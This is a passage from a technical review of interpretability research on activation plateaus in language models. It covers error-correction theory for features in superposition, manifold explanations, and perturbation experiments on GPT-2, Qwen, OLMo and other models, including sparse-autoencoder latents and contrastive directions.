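g(x) = x + 0.5x(1 − x²) = 1.5x − 0.5x³.

The layer adds 0.5x(1 − x²) to the residual stream x. This addition is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so the layer leaves those values unchanged. It pushes values between 0 and 1 up towards 1, and values between −1 and 0 down towards −1.

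The slope of g is 1.5(1 − x²), which is 1.5 at 0 and 0 at ±1. Starting from 0.2 and applying g six times gives 0.296, 0.431, 0.607, 0.798, 0.943 and 0.995. Starting from −0.2 gives the same numbers with a minus sign. The two points start 0.4 apart and are 1.99 apart after six layers.

Errors shrink quickly near 1. If x = 1 − e, then g(x) = 1 − 1.5e² + 0.5e³, so the new error is roughly 1.5 times the square of the old one. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.0145 after one layer and 0.0003 after two.

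By the chain rule, the slope of several layers together is the product of their individual slopes. Every layer has a slope of 1.5 at 0, so the product there grows without limit as layers are added. The table shows this product and the smallest positive starting value that ends within 0.1 of 1.

| Layers | Slope at 0 | Smallest start that ends above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.377 |
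| 6 | 11.4 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 130 | 0.010 |

After 12 layers, nearly every starting value between −1 and 1 ends close to −1 or 1, and the boundary between the two plateaus has shrunk to a narrow zone around 0. The plateaus also end on the outer side. At x = √3 ≈ 1.73, g(x) is 0, and a slightly larger starting value becomes negative and moves to −1.

Because g maps −1 and 1 to themselves, the average slope between them is 1 for any number of layers. Flattening near the ends must therefore make the middle steeper.

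The network's response can also be steep around an activation after a few layers and flat after several more. At x = 0.2, the combined slope is 1.44 after one layer and 2.41 after three, but 0.21 after six, because by then the point has reached the flat part of g. Whether 0.2 appears to lie on a plateau therefore depends on the layer at which the experimenter measures the response.

Depth has this effect only because of the shape of g. Repeating x → 1.1x stretches all distances equally and creates no plateaus, and repeating x → 0.9x eventually makes the output nearly constant everywhere. The layers of a real network differ from each other, so to create plateaus they would need to shrink differences around the points where natural activations arrive and stretch differences between those points. Nonaka speculates that MLP layers do something like this by repeatedly pushing the residual stream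 towards a nearby real activation. This speculation is based partly on an experiment on GPT-2 that traced the boundaries mainly to its MLP layers. The example shows that such layers would produce plateaus, but it doesn't explain why training would create such layers.

### Interference and error correction

A network's output may be flat around some activations because the network computes with features in superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Features are in superposition when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions, using directions that aren't quite orthogonal. Heimersheim and Mendel reasoned that a network computing with such features needs some form of error correction, which should make its output insensitive to small changes in its activations. They found activation plateaus in GPT-2 while testing this prediction. *Mathematical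 Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics.

They consider features that are either on or off, with f_k = 1 or f_k = 0. The activation is a sum of feature directions, one for each feature that is on:

a = Σ_k f_k φ_k,

where φ_k here is a vector, not the activation function. There are m features and d dimensions, with m greater than d, and at most s features are on at the same time. A later layer can read feature k by taking the dot product

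φ_k·a = f_k + Σ_{j≠k} f_j (φ_k·φ_j),

for directions of length 1. The second part is interference. It would be zero if all directions were orthogonal, but there is no room for more than d orthogonal directions in d dimensions.

In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about ±0.036. If five features are on, the interference on any other feature is typically about √5 × 0.036 ≈ 0.08. A feature that is off then reads as about ±0.08 instead of 0, which is harmless if a layer only needs to distinguish 0 from 1.

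Interference grows when the network computes with these readings. A single ReLU unit can compute whether two features are both on, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first feature is on and the second is off, and each reads 0.08 too high. The unit then outputs ReLU(1.08 + 0.08 − 1) = 0.16 when the correct answer is 0. If the next layer combines two readings that are both 0.16 too high, the error becomes 0.32, and after a third layer it is 0.64, which puts the output closer to 1 than to the correct answer of 0.

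Real errors don't all have the same sign, so doubling at every layer is a bad case. Hänni and colleagues say only that the error of this simple construction could grow exponentially. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains that accumulating errors had also limited an earlier technique to a single layer, and gives a different construction that eliminates the error and works at any depth.

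Hänni and colleagues solve the problem by placing an error-correction layer after every layer that computes. The basic component of an error-correction layer is the function

round(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3).

The function is 0 for x below 1/3, rises with a slope of 3 between 1/3 and 2/3, and is 1 for x above 2/3. It therefore maps readings of 0.16 and 1.16 to exactly 0 and 1. Adding shifted copies of this function produces a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each integer from −2 to 2.

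A layer with fewer neurons than features can't have a separate staircase for each feature, so the features must share neurons. The layer first reads every feature. Each feature that is on then adds +1 or −1 to each neuron in a small random set of about √(d/s) neurons, or about 12 if d is 768 and s is 5. With only five features on, most neurons receive a contribution from at most one. Each neuron's value is therefore an integer plus some error, and the staircase rounds it to that integer.

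If every neuron is within 1/3 of the correct integer, rounding removes the incoming error entirely. The output contains new interference because the features are again in superposition, but the size of this interference doesn't depend on the old error, so the error stops accumulating. Hänni and colleagues alternate between layers that compute and layers that correct errors. The resulting networks of width d can compute on roughly d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, to any depth polynomial in the number of features.

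The same mechanism would remove a small perturbation δ that an experimenter adds. If δ leaves every neuron within 1/3 of its correct integer, the layer's output doesn't change. Once δ pushes some neurons past 1/3, the output changes at three times the normal rate. The response therefore forms a plateau with a steep boundary.

The theory also predicts that steps in some directions leave the plateau sooner than steps in others. A step along one feature direction changes that feature's reading by the full length of the step, while a random step of the same length in 768 dimensions typically changes each reading by about 1/28 of that amount. Error correction has to suppress these small, scattered changes but preserve real features, so steps along feature directions should reach the boundary first. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who tested this prediction in six language models, point out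 that a response that depends only on a quadratic function of δ couldn't favour feature directions in this way. Such a function has at most d independent sensitive directions, too few to favour all m features over their mixtures.

This theory isn't established for real models, because its guarantees hold only for sufficiently large d, and GPT-2 small seems far too narrow for this construction. With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions and five of them on, each neuron would collect the readings of about 161 features. If each reading has an error of 0.08 with a random sign, the total error is typically about 0.08 × √161 ≈ 1.0, three times what the staircase can tolerate. A trained network might use a more efficient method, but the proof doesn't show that one exists.

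The theory also assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may be neither binary nor sparse. If a network instead represents the strength of a sentiment as a number between 0 and 1, rounding that number would destroy information the network needs, so this kind of error correction shouldn't create a plateau along the sentiment direction.

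Finally, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with a limited number of hidden units. Unlike the theoretical constructions, the trained network used a dense solution in which every neuron contributed to every output. The experiment tested only the computation step, so it doesn't show whether networks learn error correction. *A tale of three theories*, an essay on a related denoising task, notes that the theorists' paper doesn't address whether a trained two-layer network would learn to manage interference.

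### Correct behaviour as an explanation

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader argued that plateaus would appear even without superposition if the model represents information along particular directions, reads it off along those directions, and behaves correctly on real data, where small variations in the input usually don't affect the correct behaviour.

For example, suppose a model answers the same exam question several times, each time after a different set of worked examples. The activations will be similar but not identical, and the correct answer is the same each time. If the model reliably gives this answer, its output can't change much between these activations. This requirement doesn't limit how sensitive the output can be around an artificial activation that no text produces.

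The second condition explains why the effect of a step depends on its direction. A small random step barely changes any reading, but a step along a direction that the model reads changes the reading for that direction a lot.

This explanation needs fewer assumptions than error correction, but it is incomplete on its own. A linear reading r·(a + δ) = r·a + r·δ changes in proportion to δ. If r·δ is small, the response has a gentle slope, not a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Some nonlinear part of the network still has to remove the small changes. Heimersheim similarly replied that the results still seem to need some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

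Correct behaviour also constrains the network only for variations that occur in real data. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and real data vary only in the first. Training can make the output insensitive to small changes in the first coordinate, but the output could still depend steeply on the second without causing any errors. Most random directions in a 768-dimensional space may be more like the second coordinate than the first. To explain plateaus in random directions, we would have to assume that the insensitivity learned from real variations extends to variations absent from the data.

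### The manifold explanation

Real activations may lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the activation space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus could come from a mechanism that maps activations slightly off this surface back onto it. Such a mechanism wouldn't need to be connected to individual feature directions.

In a simple case, all real activations lie on the unit circle in a plane, and the network divides every vector by its length. Starting at (1, 0), a step outwards to (1.2, 0) has no effect on the output, because the network maps the point back to (1, 0). A step of the same size along the circle's tangent, to (1, 0.2), moves the output by 0.197, nearly the full length of the step. A step inwards also has no effect until it passes the centre. At (−0.1, 0), the nearest point on the circle is (−1, 0), on the opposite side from the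 start, and the output jumps there.

In high dimensions, most of a random perturbation points away from the surface. If the surface has 50 dimensions in a space of 768, only about √(50/768) ≈ 26% of the length of a random step lies along it. Removing the rest would reduce the response to about a quarter, making the slope shallower but not completely flat. A sharp boundary also requires the perturbed activation to end up near a different part of the surface, as in the step across the circle.

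Some results of Finlayson and colleagues fit this explanation. At many layers, artificial activations with similar statistics to natural ones shrink instead of growing. For an activation to shrink, what the layer adds has to point against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions. As the artificial activations pass through more layers, their growth approaches that of natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as movement towards a more natural region. This evidence is indirect, because an activation could start growing at the natural rate without being close to any natural activation. The same results would also be expected if the layers were correcting interference.

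Finlayson and colleagues also find velocity barriers between pairs of natural activations but not between pairs of artificial ones. The barriers suggest separate basins. A single smooth surface wouldn't necessarily have them, since moving along it should change the output steadily. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional surface of their own.

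### What would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap. Correct behaviour is a reason for training to favour flatness, while error correction and a return to the manifold are ways the layers might achieve it. Error correction can also be a special case of returning to the manifold. In the model of Hänni and colleagues, the valid activations are isolated points, one for each permitted combination of features, and the correction layer moves an activation back towards the nearest valid one.

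They still predict different results in a network whose features and data we control:

| Experiment | Error correction for superposition | Correct behaviour with linear features | Return to a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with no more features than dimensions, at the same accuracy | Plateaus shrink or disappear | Plateaus remain | Plateaus remain if the data still lie near a surface |
| Take a small step along the data, where the correct output changes steadily | Flat if the layers round the feature, otherwise no prediction | Output changes steadily | Output changes steadily |
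| Take a small step in a direction in which the data never vary | Little response unless the step aligns with a feature | No prediction | Little response, whether or not the step aligns with a feature |

The first experiment is the clearest test of the superposition explanation. A network with enough dimensions can give every feature its own orthogonal direction, which leaves no interference to correct. The two networks would need the same depth and equal accuracy on the same kind of task, since depth and accuracy could both affect plateaus. If the plateaus were just as wide without superposition, interference couldn't be the main reason for them.

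The third experiment would then help distinguish between the other two explanations. If the network removed steps in directions that never occur in the data, correct behaviour on the data wouldn't be enough to explain the removal, and a mechanism that returns activations to the manifold would be more likely. If the output responded strongly to such steps, the manifold explanation would be wrong for that network.

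These tests are difficult in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features or a map of the surface its activations lie on. Small networks avoid this problem, but they provide evidence about training only if they learn their own weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a toy denoising network with known features, but they fixed its weight matrices at random and tuned only a few settings. Their network can therefore show what error correction looks like, but not whether training produces it.

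## Perturbation experiments on natural and synthetic activations

Researchers can look for plateaus in a trained language model without knowing what causes them. They compare natural activations with synthetic ones built to share some of their statistical properties. If the output is more stable around the natural activations, the shared properties aren't enough to explain that stability.

### The comparison in GPT-2

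Heimersheim and Mendel gave GPT-2 small 10-token sequences from OpenWebText. They perturbed only the activation at the last position, just before the second of the model's 12 blocks (block 1, counting from 0), and measured the response in the logits or in a late layer. Some runs started from a natural activation and others from a random vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. In both cases, they moved the activation towards other random vectors.

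Rotating natural activations at constant length barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40°, whereas rotating random vectors increased it immediately.

Turning an activation of length 56 by 40° moves it a straight-line distance of about 38. Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two natural activations at about 50, and Giglemiani and colleagues put it at about 40 for the same layer. A random perturbation can therefore be nearly as large as the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts and still hardly affect the model's predictions.

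Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 perturbations per type and measured L2 distance instead of KL divergence. The response again grew more slowly around natural activations.

Heimersheim and Mendel also tried isotropic random vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction, and found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to them. An isotropic vector probably puts much of its length into directions in which natural activations hardly vary, so later layers may depend little on those directions. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore used vectors with realistic covariance in the rest of their experiments.

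Heimersheim cautioned that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally processes. For instance, a random vector doesn't fit the earlier tokens of a prompt the way a natural activation does. In some of their experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed most of this difference by deleting all context except the marker that opens the text, and natural activations still differed from synthetic ones. However, they measured how the length of an activation grows from layer to layer, so their finding doesn't settle the question for the response curves in GPT-2.

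When Heimersheim perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, the difference between natural and random vectors disappeared. Converting the final residual stream into probabilities therefore can't explain the difference, and the layers in between must contribute. Heimersheim has since become less confident in a companion result on sensitive directions, because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found a problem with its baseline. The plateau experiment doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of starting point move towards random targets.

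### Boundaries between natural activations

If two natural activations lie on separate plateaus, a path between them should cross a boundary. Janiak and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-0.5B with three pairs of prompts they considered dissimilar and three they considered similar. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last token. In one dissimilar pair, a sentence about a house stopped after either "was very" or "was in", and the model's top next-token predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively.

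For the dissimilar pairs, the output stayed nearly constant close to both ends of the path and jumped in between. The logit difference between the top two predictions followed a similar curve, so the predictions changed in the jump, not only the final activation. For the similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate.

This pattern comes from training rather than from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books through OLMo models at different stages of training. The curves were close to straight before training and became sharper as it progressed. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

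The typical curve could become sharper because more pairs of activations end up on different plateaus or because the existing boundaries become narrower. To look for both changes, Janiak and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space, each passing through three natural activations. They coloured each point by how close its output was to the outputs of those three. In OLMo-7B, the map is a smooth gradient before training. Over 2.75 trillion tokens of training, it turns into patches of solid colour with increasingly sharp borders. In a few slices, one patch appears to split into two, so both changes may occur.

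Larger models also have sharper curves. Depth could explain this for the two OLMo models, but it is less likely to fully explain it for the Qwen2 family, because Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers. Janiak and colleagues call these experiments preliminary in another version of the work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024).

Janiak and colleagues also found the effect beyond the first layer. When they replaced the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

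The number of gates that change sign along a path suggests that plateaus are far larger than activation regions. This count covers only one layer, whose 4,864 gates are about 4% of the total in Qwen2-0.5B. Janiak and colleagues still describe their evidence on plateau size as indirect. They have followed paths through plateaus but haven't measured a plateau's volume or counted the plateaus.

The evidence that plateaus follow meaning is weaker. In a larger sample of book passages, Janiak and colleagues found that pairs with almost straight curves (maximum slope below 1.2) consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different tokens. However, passages that end in the same token can have very different meanings. For example, the curve between "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the" was nearly straight.

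After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so two passages that both end in "the" may have similar activations there even if they are about different things. Because the context also stays the same, the output may hardly change along the path. A curve of relative distance wouldn't show this.

The handpicked examples don't separate meaning from prediction either. One of the dissimilar pairs describes a woman picking up the phone to call "her" or "him". The two sentences are close in meaning, but the model's top predictions are "mom" and a full stop. The results fit the idea that plateaus group activations by predicted next token at least as well as the idea that plateaus group them by meaning. In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable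 models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

### Activations assembled from latents

Researchers can construct more realistic synthetic activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that they train to convert an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the activation from the list. The rebuilt activation is

â = b + Σ_i z_i d_i,

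where b is a fixed offset, d_i is the direction of entry i in the list, and z_i is its value. Each entry is called a latent, and it is active when its value isn't zero. Researchers hope that individual latents correspond to features that the model uses.

Giglemiani and colleagues found that, among GPT-2 activations that the SAE reconstructs well, a typical one has about 21 active latents. The strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total and the next strongest for about 10%. If an activation were just a collection of latents with no internal structure, replacing its latents with others should give an equally realistic activation.

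Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by replacing the latents in a natural activation while keeping their values. Their frequency-matched recipe replaces each latent with one that is active about equally often. Their structured recipe also copies some of the geometry. They choose a new strongest latent at a realistic angle to the old one, then choose the others so that their angles to the new strongest latent match the original angles.

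In one test, Giglemiani and colleagues perturbed natural activations towards the synthetic ones and recorded the step at which the response rose most steeply. In another, they perturbed the synthetic activations towards random vectors and recorded when the L2 response crossed 20. The mismatch score in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the steepest steps.

| Type of activation | Mean step of steepest rise, as target | Mismatch with natural targets | Crossing of 20, as starting point |
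|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 41.1 | 0 | Latest |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | Earlier than natural, similar to random |
| Frequency-matched | 49.6 | 0.28 | Earliest |
| Random with realistic covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 | Earlier than natural, similar to structured |

The structured activations therefore resemble natural ones as targets but not as starting points. A path towards a synthetic target begins on the plateau of a natural activation, so the target only needs to lie in a realistic direction and at a realistic distance. The result for a path that starts from a synthetic activation depends on the region around that activation. The structured activations' success as targets is also partly due to distance, since they lie closer to the natural starting points than frequency-matched activations do.

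When Giglemiani and colleagues rebuilt natural activations from those activations' own SAE latents, the results still had plateaus, so imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain why the synthetic activations lack them. As targets, the rebuilt activations were almost identical to the originals, with a mismatch of only 0.02. The right combination of latents can therefore produce an activation with a plateau, but the synthetic recipes produce the wrong combinations. For example, they don't account for which latents tend to occur together. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that the angles between latents in their synthetic activations didn't closely match those in natural ones.

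Length could also contribute to the difference, because none of the recipes fixes the length of the finished activation. If the new latents point in more varied directions than the old ones, they partly cancel and produce a shorter vector. A step of 0.5 is then a larger fraction of the vector's length and turns it by a larger angle. Repeating the test with rotations of equal angle would remove this effect.

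### Norm growth around natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues looked for differences between natural and synthetic activations in three much larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They used three kinds of synthetic activation:

- Norm-matched activations have random directions and realistic lengths.
- Shuffled activations exchange values between natural activations, separately for each coordinate.
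- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations.

Shuffling keeps the values of each coordinate but breaks the relations between coordinates. For example, it could turn the activations (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30) into (1, 30), (2, 10) and (3, 20). The second coordinate is then no longer ten times the first. Gaussian activations preserve this kind of linear relation but lose more complicated structure, such as clusters.

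At most layers, norm growth (output length divided by input length) was moderate around a natural activation and much higher further along the circle. The natural activation often sat on a small peak inside this region of moderate growth. Norm-matched activations lay outside such regions. Shuffled and Gaussian activations lay inside them but not on the small peak, and many layers shortened them.

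A short calculation shows how much the layers must oppose an activation to shrink it. If a layer adds Δ to x, then

‖x + Δ‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The vector x + Δ is shorter than x only if x·Δ is below −‖Δ‖²/2. If x has length 10 and Δ has length 3, the cosine of the angle between them must be below −0.15. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016, so the shrinkage is systematic.

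Finlayson and colleagues tested how well norm growth separates natural from synthetic activations, using a classifier with a simple growth threshold. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows the results for Gaussian activations, along with those of a second classifier based on the barrier between pairs.

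| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, weakest layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 (layer 18) | 0.555 (layer 31) | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 (layer 21) | 0.618 (layer 1) | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 (layer 26) | 0.478 (layer 36) | 0.938 |

Natural activations are recognisable at many layers but not throughout the network. The best results are impressive, but each is the highest value from 13 or 15 layers. Scores at the weakest layers in Llama and Qwen are close to chance, and even in the middle of Qwen, the score falls to 0.690 at layer 16.

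### Output speed near one activation and between two

To study stability, Finlayson and colleagues measured how fast the output changes along the circle. It changed slowly around natural activations and fastest at about 90° on either side, where the point on the circle is a random vector of the same norm. The output is therefore less sensitive to changes in natural activations than to changes in these random vectors.

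However, Finlayson and colleagues found that synthetic activations also lie in low-speed basins, so speed at the activation alone doesn't distinguish them from natural ones. Over a single layer, the speed profiles of the two don't differ significantly either. This limits the conclusion from GPT-2, because low local sensitivity isn't specific to activations that come from text, at least over a single layer.

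Natural and synthetic activations differ when the circle passes through two activations and the measurement covers several layers, because only natural pairs generally have a velocity barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues used the height of this barrier to distinguish a new set of 128 natural pairs from synthetic pairs, with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984 for Gaussian pairs and 0.980 to 0.996 for shuffled pairs.

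Synthetic activations don't lack barriers simply because they are closer together. For two independent activations x and x′ from the same distribution, the average squared distance is

E‖x − x′‖² = 2 Σ_i Var(x_i),

where Var(x_i) is the variance of coordinate i. Shuffled and Gaussian activations keep these variances, so their pairs are about as far apart as natural pairs.

Clusters of natural activations could explain the missing barriers. Suppose natural activations have a value close to either −1 or 1 along some direction, and the network has a boundary at 0. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts about 38% of its samples between −0.5 and 0.5, where natural activations never occur. These samples have realistic statistics but don't clearly belong to either group. Finlayson and colleagues mapped a similar arrangement in OLMo, with separate basins around natural activations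 packed into one hemisphere, and used these basins to steer models from one kind of output to another.

### Why the synthetic controls behave differently

Heimersheim and Mendel's random vectors, Giglemiani and colleagues' random vectors and Finlayson and colleagues' Gaussian activations are all constructed in the same way. GPT-2's output changes sooner around such vectors than around natural activations, but Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference in the speed of change over one layer of a larger model. Since the construction is the same, it can't explain why these results differ.

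Depth is a likely reason, because Giglemiani and colleagues measured the response after 11 blocks, and a small difference at each block could add up. If every block damped perturbations around natural activations by just 5% more than around synthetic ones, the natural response would be 43% smaller after 11 blocks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that plateaus become more pronounced as the distance between perturbation and measurement grows, citing Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), *Activation plateaus*.

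The two groups also perturbed activations in different directions. Giglemiani and colleagues moved towards random vectors with realistic covariance, while Finlayson and colleagues used random tangent directions for their circles through single activations. If those tangents were isotropic, they may mostly have pointed in directions that hardly affect the models' outputs, as isotropic directions do in GPT-2. That would make any difference between natural and synthetic activations harder to detect.

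A third reason is that the absence of barriers around synthetic activations could make them appear less stable in a threshold test. Suppose the output ends up 60 units from where it started, both on a path with a barrier and on a path without one. If the response rises evenly on the path without a barrier, it crosses a threshold of 20 a third of the way along. If the rise on the other path is concentrated in a barrier at the midpoint, it crosses 20 close to halfway.

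These explanations could all be true, but the experiments also used different models and layers, so none of them is certain. A direct test would use the same activations and directions in one model and measure both speed and threshold crossings after one, four and 11 blocks. If the crossings differed only after many blocks, depth would be the main reason.

### Random perturbations and the worst case

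These experiments show that some language models are stable under random perturbations of internal activations, but not that they are stable under the worst perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim emphasise that the stability of natural activations depends on the direction of the perturbation.

GPT-2's tolerance of 40° doesn't rule out a much closer boundary in some directions. Turning an activation of length 56 by 40° adds a component of length 36 at right angles to the original. If that component points in an isotropic random direction, typically only about 1/28 of its length, or 1.3, lies along any one sensitive direction. A boundary could therefore be just over 1° away in that direction. This figure is only a rough guide, because Heimersheim and Mendel's random directions weren't isotropic.

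Most of these experiments also perturb a single position and measure the effect on the next token. During text generation, later tokens attend to the perturbed position too, so a perturbation that barely changes the next prediction could still affect later text.

An attacker who can only change the prompt may be unable to produce the most damaging activation, in which case the worst internal perturbation overstates the danger. But changing one word can move the activation directly to another plateau, as happened when "her" became "him". The width of the first plateau does not protect against this, because the new activation need not be close to the old one.

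## Experiments on which directions leave the plateau first

How far an activation can move before the output changes depends on the direction. The distance might be 2 units along one direction and 20 along another, and the average, 11, would be far from both. Several experiments have therefore compared directions around the same activation, mainly to test whether directions that carry meaning leave the plateau sooner than others.

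### Steps towards another natural activation

Heimersheim and Mendel made the first such comparison in GPT-2 small. They moved a natural activation either towards another natural activation or towards a random vector with realistic mean and covariance. The output changed sooner on the way to the natural activation, whether they moved the activation in a straight line or rotated it.

They had expected this result because the theory of error correction predicts that steps along feature directions leave the plateau first. The difference between two natural activations should consist of only a couple of hundred features, so a step along it is concentrated in fewer features than a random step.

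A step from an activation a towards another activation b also removes some of a. If a and b have the same length and are 60° apart, a step of length 10 towards b reduces the component along a by 5. Such a step could change the output because it adds features of b or because it removes features of a.

Lee and Heimersheim separated the two effects in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Their new baselines, called mixtures, use the difference between two activations other than a. If those two have the same length and angle to a, their components along a cancel. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 6, at every position of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence. In the table, b and c are natural activations, and r and r′ are random vectors with realistic mean and covariance.

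| Direction | Average effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Smallest |
| r − r′ | Larger than isotropic |
| b − c | Almost the same as r − r′ |
| r − a | Larger than r − r′ |
| b − a | Larger than both b − c and r − a |

When neither direction subtracts a, natural activations have almost no advantage over random vectors with the same covariance, which is why Heimersheim lost some confidence in the original result.

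The correction leaves the gap between the original directions, b − a and r − a, unexplained. Both subtract a, so subtraction alone can't account for it. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the gap with rotation, which removes a at the same rate whatever the target. The gap may depend on where the path leads. A path along b − a leads to another natural activation, which probably has its own plateau, while paths along r − a and b − c generally don't reach one. If so, the early result would be evidence about boundaries between natural activations, not about the sensitivity of individual features.

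Two findings held after the correction. Directions with realistic covariance have more effect than isotropic ones, and directions that remove part of the original activation have more effect than those that don't. The second finding depends on the metric. In the forum version of the work, Lee and Heimersheim found a minimal difference for perturbations at layer 2 when they measured the response in L2 distance.

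### How the baseline changes the result for SAE latents

The choice of baseline also affects what these experiments imply about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than an isotropic random step of the same length, and called these reconstruction errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the finding, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared the errors with mixtures instead. The match was close at layer 6 but varied at other layers.

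They also perturbed activations along the directions of single SAE latents that were not active in the text. All of these directions had more effect than isotropic ones. Some had more effect than mixtures and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it typically uses at once. Directions from SAEs that use fewer latents had stronger effects. Those latents may be closer to the features GPT-2 uses. The forum version raises the alternative that they simply point along directions in which activations vary a lot.

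The latents of end-to-end SAEs didn't have stronger effects than those of ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end training aims to preserve the model's predictions as well as the activation, which could help it find the directions that matter. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end latents are closer to isotropic. They also caution that their averages over about two million tokens can hide the shape of individual curves, including any plateau.

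### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is more likely to represent a single feature than the difference between two unrelated activations is. Researchers construct one from two sets of prompts, matched in pairs that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. Differences in subject matter and grammar mostly cancel, leaving, in this example, a direction related to gender.

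*Finding features in transformers*, an early update from the project that led to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's paper, tested such directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They included directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female. The response rose at much smaller angles along these directions than along random ones, even though the random directions were differences between natural activations and so had realistic covariance. Unlike the 2024 comparison, this one used rotation throughout. The result also held along straight lines.

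The text began to change at roughly the angle where the activation left the plateau and the response first rose above zero. In Qwen 3, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80%, when the activation had turned about 20° towards Mandarin.

In most of these tests, SAE latents behaved much like random directions, whether the experimenters chose latents active on the prompt or picked latents at random. A latent can have a readable meaning even if the model isn't especially sensitive to its direction.

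### A model of how two directions combine

A contrastive direction might leave the plateau early only because it lies in a generally sensitive part of activation space. If so, a mixture of two contrastive directions should leave just as early. Under error correction for superposition, the mixture should leave later because it spreads the signal over two features. Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured this in 2024, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested it in June 2026.

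They model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F( Σ_i w_i |f_i·v|^p ).

Each f_i is a unit vector, and w_i is the network's sensitivity to perturbations in that direction. The exponent p controls how perturbations along different directions combine. The function F turns the sum into a response and can be flat at first, so a plateau is possible for any p.

Suppose two directions are at right angles and both have weight 1. A perturbation of length 1 along the first gives a sum of 1. Splitting it evenly between the two gives a projection of 0.707 onto each. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at p = 2, so splitting makes no difference. At p = 2.4 the sum is 0.87, and at p = 10 it is 0.06. The larger p is, the more a perturbation has to concentrate on one direction to have an effect.

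To estimate p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first make the two directions d₁ and d₂ orthogonal to the activation a and to each other. They then rotate a towards the mixture

d(ψ) = cos ψ · d₁ + sin ψ · d₂,

where ψ runs from 0°, which is d₁ alone, to 90°, which is d₂ alone. Turning a by an angle θ moves it by ‖a‖ sin θ along d(ψ). The projections onto d₁ and d₂ are therefore ‖a‖ sin θ cos ψ and ‖a‖ sin θ sin ψ.

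The plateau ends where the response reaches the pair's threshold, which happens when the sum inside F reaches some fixed level ξ. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles along d₁ and d₂ alone. Then w₁(‖a‖ sin θ₁)^p = ξ, and the same holds for w₂ and θ₂. Substituting these weights into the condition for a mixture removes ξ and ‖a‖ and leaves

(sin θ(ψ) cos ψ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ(ψ) sin ψ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

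This is the equation of a superellipse. If we plot the first bracket against the second, the edge of the plateau is part of a circle at p = 2, bulges outwards for p above 2, and approaches a square as p → ∞. In that limit the two directions have independent thresholds, and a mixture leaves the plateau only when its projection onto one of them reaches that direction's threshold.

For an even mixture of two directions with the same plateau-breaking angle θ₀, ψ is 45° and the equation becomes

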